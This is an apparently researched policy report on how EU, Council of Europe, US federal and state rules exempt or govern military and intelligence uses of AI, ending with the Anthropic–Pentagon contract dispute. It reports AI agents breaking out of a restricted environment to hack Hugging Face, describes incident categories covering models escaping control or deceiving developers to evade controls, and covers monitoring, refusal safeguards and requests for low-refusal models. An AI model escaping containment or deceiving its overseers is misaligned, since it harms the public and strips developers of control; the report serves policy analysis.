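The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places duties on sellers and users of AI systems and, separately, on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Sellers and users have the most duties when a use is "high-risk", as many uses in policing and medicine are. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Their developers must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

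Article 2(3), as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private contractor when it sorts intercepted messages for an agency.

A company that sells the same software to an army and a police force must comply with the Act, because the software's purpose isn't exclusively military. Under the Act's Recital 24, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, an agency may use a product sold for civilian or police work for national security without the Act applying, even if the product isn't modified. But if an army lends its drone-tracking software to the police for a football match, the Act applies to that use, and the police must make sure the software complies.

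The provider of a model on public sale keeps its duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act when an intelligence agency also uses the model. A model that a French company built only for French intelligence would probably be exempt. This is not certain, because the Act's national security exclusion mentions AI "systems" while those two articles regulate "models", but Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security. An American company that sells a model only to an American agency doesn't put it on the EU market, so the Act wouldn't apply even without the exclusion.

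It is also unclear whether a developer must report a serious incident that happens when an agency uses its public model for national security. The developer has a duty to report serious incidents, but the Act does not cover that use.

Lawyers disagree about how far the exclusion extends. The Act covers policing, but a counter-terrorism unit could describe much of its work as national security. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that this line is hard to draw and that other laws and EU case law may narrow the exclusion. In *Privacy International* (2020), for example, the EU Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain made phone companies hand over data to its intelligence agencies. A court could apply the same reasoning to a private AI developer's duties. The words "regardless of the type of entity" count against that reading, and a court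 would have to settle the question.

### A treaty with a wider exemption

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, requires states to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, without that condition.

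The Convention's "related to" is broader than the AI Act's "exclusively for". A state could exempt work that is only partly for national security, possibly including a company's work on a model that it also sells to the public. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies whatever kind of entity does the work.

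The convention binds states, so a developer's duties depend on how each state puts it into national law. According to an official text on EU Monitor, the EU will do this mostly through the AI Act, so the convention is unlikely to fill the gap that the Act leaves. The convention also may not be in force yet. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and did not have them in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

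### Federal agencies in the United States

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for US agencies' own use of AI. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the current rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They don't cover AI used "as a component of a National Security System". US law defines a *national security system* as an information system that is used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions, or that holds classified information. Ordinary payroll, logistics and personnel systems usually don't count.

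M-25-21 exempts different bodies from different rules:

- **National security systems:** none of the memorandum applies, whichever agency runs them.
- **Intelligence agencies:** even their other systems are exempt from the rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that forms a main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety. The memorandum only encourages these agencies to follow them.
- **The Defense Department:** it must follow the high-impact rules outside national security systems, but it doesn't have to list its uses of AI in a public inventory.

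Suppose the Pentagon uses a chatbot on GenAI.mil to help decide which civilian employees to promote. M-25-21 presumes this use is high-impact, so the department must test the system first, assess its likely effects, monitor it and let employees appeal to a person. The department can waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct critical operations, but it must tell OMB within 30 days. If officers used the same chatbot inside a targeting system, none of these requirements would apply. Whether the public can buy the model makes no difference, because M-25-21 binds agencies, not developers.

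OMB's instructions for the public AI inventories, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), tell agencies to include a use when they are unsure, but they also leave out national security systems and everything within the intelligence community. The lack of an entry for an intelligence agency therefore doesn't show whether it uses AI. The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, exempts AI bought for national security systems, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

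### What California and New York require of developers

Two state laws take the opposite approach and regulate developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York finished amending its RAISE Act in March 2026. Both apply to "frontier models", which take more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train, and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Wiley says in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's is in force.

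*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". It defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

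Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state:

- Someone gains access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or steals or alters them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a model, which then causes death or injury.
- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows catastrophic risk has risen.

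The federal exclusion takes harm from a catastrophic risk off this list if the risk came from lawful federal activity. But a loss of control that kills someone is listed separately. As worded, the law would require a developer to report it even if it happened at a federal agency. Lawyers could also dispute whether a model that disobeys its federal users is carrying out "lawful activity of the federal government".

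A federal contract can also override parts of SB 53, which does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. If the Pentagon's contract forbids a company to tell outsiders about failures, the company may no longer have to report them to California, though its other duties remain. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes exceptions for universities and a state research consortium but not for federal contracts. Federal secrecy law would still stop a developer from sending classified details to New York.

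In California, a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model even if it sells the model only to an agency for the agency's own work. The duty applies when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, and an agency is a third party. The developer can redact details to protect national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. Sharing a model mainly so that someone can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so pre-release testing triggers no report.

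New York's law uses the same definition but covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A California company could therefore build a model solely for an agency in Maryland without being subject to New York's law, although the law would probably apply if the company also sold the model to the public. The law also wouldn't cover an agency that trained its own model, because only nongovernmental bodies count as developers.

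Illinois has joined the two states with a law that adds yearly outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three laws could still change or be overturned. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But in September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials for recommendations on wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

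### The same failure in a hospital, a police force and an intelligence agency

Suppose an AI agent built on a commercial model deletes or leaks 10,000 sensitive records, and nobody is hurt. Neither state law would normally require a report, because nobody has died, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent has not deceived its developer.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said that even this hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Although SB 53 didn't require anyone to report the hack, California's attorney general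 sued OpenAI over it in November, blaming the company's lack of safeguards (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*).

Most of the deadlines for the 10,000 records come from data protection law. The EU has the General Data Protection Regulation and a separate directive for police. US hospitals follow the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA).

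| Setting | Who must be told | By when | Does the public hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, EU | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Not necessarily |
| | Patients, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | Those patients do |
| | AI regulator, for a serious incident in a high-risk system | 15 days | Not necessarily |
| Police force, EU | The same authorities, and people at high risk | The same, but police may delay or withhold notice to individuals | Perhaps not |
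| Intelligence agency, EU | Nobody, under the AI Act or EU data protection law | No deadline | Only if national law requires it or someone chooses to tell |
| Hospital, US | Patients and the federal health department, after a leak | 60 days for patients, and for the department if at least 500 people are affected | Yes, through local media, if it affects more than 500 people in one state |
| Police force, US | Depends on the state's data breach law | Varies | Varies |
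| Intelligence agency, US | No outside body, under the AI laws above | No deadline | No duty to tell it |

The AI Act's 15-day rule applies to fewer hospitals than the table might suggest, since an agent that only files records may not be high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, so a hospital should check the new text for the date its duties begin. EU data protection law treats both deleting and leaking records as breaches, but HIPAA's notice rule concerns people seeing or using records without permission, so a US hospital that lost its only copy of its records might not have to notify anyone under that rule.

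M-25-21 adds little for federal hospitals and police. It requires them to monitor high-impact AI and stop using it if they can't control the risks, but it sets no deadline for reporting a failure.

If the failure were serious enough to be covered by the state laws, the developer would have to report it within 15 days in California and, from 2027, within 72 hours in New York. If it posed an imminent danger to life, the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police. But California's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours only when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. An intelligence agency that runs a model on a secret network might never tell the developer about the failure, which would leave even a developer that wanted to comply with nothing to report.

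The public would not see the report either, because both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. They plan to publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because so few incidents are reportable, a total could be zero for years even if agencies and companies had many smaller failures.

### Why governments make these exemptions

The EU's main reason is that its founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* adds that international law is a better framework for military AI. The treaty is a good reason for the EU not to supervise a spy agency, but a weaker one for exempting a company that sells products across the single market. International law restricts attacks, but it sets no deadline for telling the public that a targeting tool failed. It had not produced a published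 finding nine months after Minab.

US officials have given a different reason. When critics objected to an earlier version of the federal rules, OMB (2024) replied that President Biden's executive order on AI required it to leave national security systems to a separate memorandum. OMB agreed that someone had to manage the risks in these systems. M-25-21 keeps the exclusion and refers to the Pentagon's and intelligence agencies' own policies. How well the risks are managed depends on those policies, which officials can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

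Critics of the Council of Europe's AI treaty argue that human rights law already shows how to deal with security needs. CINGO, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council, starts from the European Convention on Human Rights in *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023). That older treaty has no general exemption for national security. It lets a state restrict some rights, such as privacy, to protect security, but the state must have a legal basis and show that the restriction is necessary, and judges can disagree. If all national security uses are exempt, the state doesn't have to make that case for a particular system.

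The most practical reason for an exemption is secrecy, because a detailed incident report could reveal an agency's methods or targets. California's lawmakers had a similar worry about companies' reports, but they made the reports confidential instead of dropping the requirement. An agency could also report in confidence, though only to a body with security clearance, which a state emergency office generally lacks.

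## Oversight inside the military and intelligence agencies

Where public AI laws don't apply, the AI systems that armies and intelligence agencies adopt are subject to rules the government has written for its own staff. Roughly in order, a policy permits or forbids the use, testers try out the system, an official approves it, operators work within whatever limits remain, and someone may investigate if something goes wrong. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the main US policy for this process and gave officials three to four months to write most of its replacement.

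### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. The memorandum was not meant to slow adoption, and its full name, recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, begins with "Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Most of the limits on AI use were in a companion framework. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by a privacy group, explains that the framework banned some uses, marked others as high-impact, and set minimum practices for managing their risks.

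Banned uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Before an agency put AI to a high-impact use, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, it had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It also had to monitor the system afterwards. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements, and nobody outside the executive branch enforced them.

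Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. EPIC objects that the new memorandum contains no equivalent. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the change as a move from putting governance first to putting speed first.

Under the old framework, intelligence analysts who wanted a model to pick out possible terrorists from travel records would have had to complete the listed steps or get a waiver. Under the public text of NSPM-11, the use must be lawful, the system must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and someone must test it rigorously. The memorandum doesn't set a passing standard or name anyone outside the agency to check the results. It leaves such details to later documents.

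### Who is accountable, and for what

NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for not using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and for respecting civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's summary calls commanders "personally accountable", but the memorandum sets no penalty.

The clause is narrower than it first appears. A commander whose staff used AI to spy on Americans unlawfully would breach it. The clause wouldn't obviously apply if the commander's software proposed a foreign school as a target. The law of war and military discipline would still apply, as they did before AI. EPIC also objects to the clause's references to "American citizens", because the US Constitution also protects noncitizens.

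The White House memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from a loss of performance or data in an AI system, whether from a malfunction or an attack. The definition does not include telling anyone else about the incident. It also does not clearly cover a system that works as designed on bad information, which is what investigators reportedly found in the Minab case. The memorandum never uses the term in the sections that give orders. The classified annex may use it, or the definition may be intended for later guidance.

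### What officials had to write by October

| Document | Who must write it | Due in 2026 | Will it be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary | 3 September | Not specified, but the current version is |
| Policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB | 3 September | Not specified |
| Classified annex | Not specified | 3 September | No |
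| Standard methods for testing AI | Defense secretary, through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence | 3 October | "Where appropriate" |
| Strategy for managing AI risks | The same three officials | 3 October | After White House review |

The Pentagon appears to have missed the first deadline. In early December it had not publicly announced a new Directive 3000.09, and its website still had the January 2023 version. It did issue other AI rules around the time of the deadline. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on writing software with AI took effect on 8 September.

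It is less clear what happened to the other documents. An annex can be finished without the public knowing, and the October deadline for the testing methods was only for sending a draft to the White House. The policy for national security systems matters most because it replaces the old framework. It must include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". If it followed those rules closely, it would restore much of what Trump rescinded, including testing before high-impact use.

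Until that policy is in force, agencies have their own older rules, which NSPM-11 directs them to revise once the new guidance is out. Those rules now apply to a lot of new AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed of the public rules. The department first issued it in 2012. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them, but no major new limits.

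The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. For an autonomous weapon, the main steps are:

1. Three senior officials review the proposal before formal development starts.
2. Lawyers check that the weapon would comply with the law of war.
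3. Testers check that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and that it stops or asks for instructions when it can't do what the commander intended.
4. Senior officials review it again before troops receive it.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, and so are some defensive weapons, such as ship's guns that an operator supervises as they fire at incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews, but not the legal check, in urgent cases.

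Every weapon under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that this phrase has no agreed definition and that US diplomats have called it deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the situation. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official nevertheless said that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop". That may describe how the military uses its weapons today, but the directive would let officials approve a weapon that works without a human operator.

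For this report, the directive's scope matters more than how strict its reviews are. It covers a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself but not unarmed systems, so a chatbot that summarises intercepted messages is exempt, however much an analyst relies on it. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it didn't apply when the NSA explored using Mythos in offensive hacking. The uses in which an agency is most likely to have a head start with a commercial model are therefore mostly outside the directive.

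Software that proposes targets is hard to classify. If an officer approves each target, the missile then fired is at most semi-autonomous, and the software may not count as part of the weapon at all. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that plans operations or advises commanders belongs. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition already covers such software if it can select a target and order an attack without an operator, but that officials still look mainly at the drone or the munition. It recommends that the update name the software explicitly. This would not necessarily cover a system like Maven if an officer really makes the choice. Under the definition, an officer who approves a long list of targets with little time to check it also counts as making the choice.

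### Testing and approval

The Pentagon has an office for independent testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 because the people who developed weapons were also judging whether the weapons worked. By law, a major weapons program can't move to full production until the director has reported on tests in realistic conditions. The report also goes to Congress, so lawmakers will know if a defense secretary goes ahead with a poor weapon.

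In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, arguing that this would remove duplicated work. The administration's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Testing would continue because the armed services have their own testers, but those testers work for the service that wants the weapon.

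Fewer people can run fewer tests, but detecting rare failures takes many. The Patriot batteries in 2003 made about one error for every 20,000 flights. To be 95% confident that a system errs less often than that, testers would need about 60,000 encounters in a row without a mistake. They can simulate that many, but only for situations somebody thought to include. The rest of the evidence has to come from failures in use, so testing also depends on people reporting those failures honestly.

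A commercial chatbot or cloud service usually isn't a major weapons programme, so the production rule doesn't delay it. Its main hurdle is security accreditation, which assesses whether the software protects data and resists attack but does very little to assess whether its answers are right. CSIS reports that the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in March 2026, so Maven may get closer scrutiny.

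Officials can also waive many approval steps. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not set by statute. On its face, this power extends to Directive 3000.09, but it does not cover the test office's role, which is set by law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would put the directive's review process into law, so the board could not waive it. The bill would also require weapons to record how they select targets.

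### Stopping a system that is already in use

A commander can switch off a system that performs badly, if someone reports the problem. For cybersecurity, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) also lets the Committee on National Security Systems, a group of four senior officials with a White House chair, order an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system from a security threat. The NSA's director can issue such orders in an emergency.

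An AI agent that copied secret files to the wrong network would clearly fall under this power. A model that mistook a school for a barracks probably wouldn't, because the system's security would be intact. The memorandum also doesn't authorize anyone to interfere with the methods needed for intelligence collection or covert action. Since the NSA is an early user of powerful models, its director could have to decide whether to restrict a tool that NSA staff depend on.

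NSPM-12 also requires new rules for reporting incidents on national security systems. The NSA's director has 60 days to propose them, the committee then has 60 days to adopt them, and agencies have another 60 to change their procedures. If everyone takes the full time, the rules reach the agencies in December 2026. Agencies will report to the NSA's director or to one of three chief information officers, all within the executive branch. Other agencies could then learn of a fault in one agency, which would help government users, but companies and the public would not learn of it directly.

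### Who can investigate

Several bodies outside the chain of command can look into a failure afterwards. The test office is in the table for comparison.

| Overseer | Sees classified work? | Has technical staff? | Can stop a system? | May publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Yes, on programmes it oversees | Yes, about half as many as before May 2025 | It can hold up full production of a major weapon | Yes, without classified details |
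| Inspectors general | Yes, with exceptions | Some | No | Yes, without classified details |
| Government Accountability Office | Often at the Pentagon, less at intelligence agencies | Yes | No | Yes, after a security review |
| Congressional committees | Yes, if agencies tell them | Few | Yes, through legislation or funding | Yes, but rarely classified material |
| Courts | Sometimes | Rarely | Yes, if they can hear the case | Yes, often with redactions |

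*Inspectors general* work inside an agency and investigate waste, abuse and failures. They can question staff, demand documents and protect whistleblowers, and they publish many reports, including the DoD Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). But they can only recommend changes. The law also lets the defense secretary stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating matters such as intelligence or operational plans, though the secretary must tell Congress why. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials. After these dismissals, an inspector general may hesitate to investigate a system the president wants in use quickly.

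*The Government Accountability Office* (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It employs engineers and computer scientists, and a president cannot easily dismiss its head. It can sue an agency that withholds records, unless the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. It is therefore better placed to examine a Pentagon logistics model than the NSA's use of Mythos.

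*Congressional committees* have the strongest formal powers, since Congress can forbid a use of AI or refuse to pay for it, but they lack information. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June 2026 to ask what the update of Directive 3000.09 would contain, and had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him. The Senate committee's vote to limit Hegseth's travel money had not produced the findings on Minab by late November. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

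The draft Senate bill would give the committees more information. It would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, though even a complete repository could stay closed to the public. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would also have to tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests. Republicans on the committee accepted text that senior Democrats had written, so the idea has support in both parties. The bill was not yet law in mid-October. The House had passed its own defense bill by then, but the Senate's was still the committee's version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

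*Courts* can order an agency to stop, but few cases about military AI would get that far. The law that allows people to sue the government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court also barred service members from suing over injuries connected with their service. One or both of these rules would have been an obstacle to a lawsuit by the families of the Patriot victims. NSPM-11, like most presidential memoranda, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

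Secrecy can end a case that gets past those rules. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of a bomber carrying secret electronic equipment and asked for the accident report. The Air Force replied that releasing it would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold it without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment, but it described an engine fire and a safety modification that the Air Force had failed to make. Judges today are more willing to read disputed documents in private, but they still tend to defer to the government's view of the danger.

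Judges can supervise a secret technical programme and make an agency correct it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees some of the NSA's surveillance, ruled in 2011 that part of the agency's collection of internet messages was unconstitutional, and the NSA changed its procedures. The public could read the ruling only in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks. The court has no general power over AI, however, and it relied on the NSA to describe its own systems accurately, which the agency had at first failed to do.

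### The case for speed and its critics

The administration argues that the old rules made Americans less safe. According to NSPM-11, earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while rivals built military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Better tools can protect troops and make strikes more precise. In this view, accountability comes from the chain of command, which runs from voters through the president to the person using the system, and adding more reviewers would make it less clear who is responsible.

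Parts of this have outside support. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the updated guidance and the plan to bring in more technical experts. CSIS argues that long delay has its own risks, because Russia learns from every use of its autonomous drones in Ukraine. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Deaths caused by an army keeping worse software matter as much as deaths caused by a hasty upgrade, but a count of AI failures would include only those from the upgrade.

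Gallego fears that taking people out of decisions to kill will make it easier to go to war. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, the person formally responsible for a strike may have had no real chance to prevent a mistake. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the update itself, because he expects the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to pass a law requiring human judgment over the use of force.

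Horowitz's confidence is better founded for weapons than for intelligence software. Soldiers soon stop trusting a drone that misses, and they say so, but an intelligence agency may never notice some of its software's mistakes and so can't report them to the developer.

The need for speed is also a better argument against some rules than others. Reviews and tests before use take time, and in a war that delay can lead to deaths. Recording a failure afterwards and reporting it to someone outside the unit causes very little delay. The old framework contained both kinds of rule, and Trump rescinded them together. The policy that was due on 3 September must contain some reporting requirements, but NSPM-11 lets its drafters decide which failures must be reported and to whom.

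## What a developer can require through its contract

Officials can rewrite the government's internal rules for military AI, but they can't change a contract unless the developer agrees. Public AI laws mostly exempt military use, and President Trump has rescinded the framework that banned some uses. Contract terms are therefore among the few limits on military AI that someone outside the government helps write. They are an odd place for public rules, though, because the two sides negotiate in private and the people a failure could harm have no say.

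### Terms a contract can contain

| Term | What it does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Lists what the buyer may and may not do with the model | The developer can't see a breach |
| Built-in refusals | The model declines some requests, whoever makes them | The buyer asks for a version that refuses less |
| Monitoring | Software or staff look for forbidden uses | The results stay on the buyer's network |
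| Incident notice | The buyer tells the developer when the model fails | Secrecy, or nobody notices the failure |
| Right to suspend | The developer stops the service after a breach | The buyer holds its own copy or has another supplier |

Anthropic relied mainly on a list of permitted uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes block it. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, only records a risk score for each request. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

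Built-in refusals work even when the developer can't see how the model is being used, but a model can't check who is asking or why. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic and its partners then had to arrange suitable access.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement. The company runs its model in the cloud behind filters that it controls and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help the military use it. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. The published wording does not require the Pentagon to tell OpenAI about failures.

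### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

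Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

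Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security and shutting it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

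Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal designation of the company followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here".

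The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The targeting software Maven had moved months earlier.

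### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company brought two cases. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government had at first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude through a back door. By the time of the ruling, it accepted that Anthropic had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust the company.

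The other case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September that court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude was a national security risk under that law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one judge in the majority worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and the other called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply equally well to the models that replaced Claude.

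Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's words pointed to other kinds of threat. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

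Even if Anthropic won its lawsuit completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's limits. Judge Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. The courts can decide whether it may also punish a supplier that refuses its terms.

### What the released contracts show

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site obtained by suing the government. The pages cover the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. Officials blacked out large parts.

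All four companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and to take part in exercises to predict the risks of future ones. In return, the Pentagon could give them test data for military uses and briefings on its missions. A developer could learn a lot about likely failures this way, but sharing test data is different from reporting what went wrong in an operation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest in relying on companies to assess the risks of their own products.

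OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 lets the company's engineers work alongside troops, including at the commands that run military operations. Officials blacked out all of its "System Oversight" section. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section, but this is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because The Intercept had not yet received their contracts for classified networks.

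The most disputed passage is in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). One document describes "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said it was not the final one. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the file was marked as a draft. OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, but there is no proof that the company agreed. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but officials blacked out its text. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

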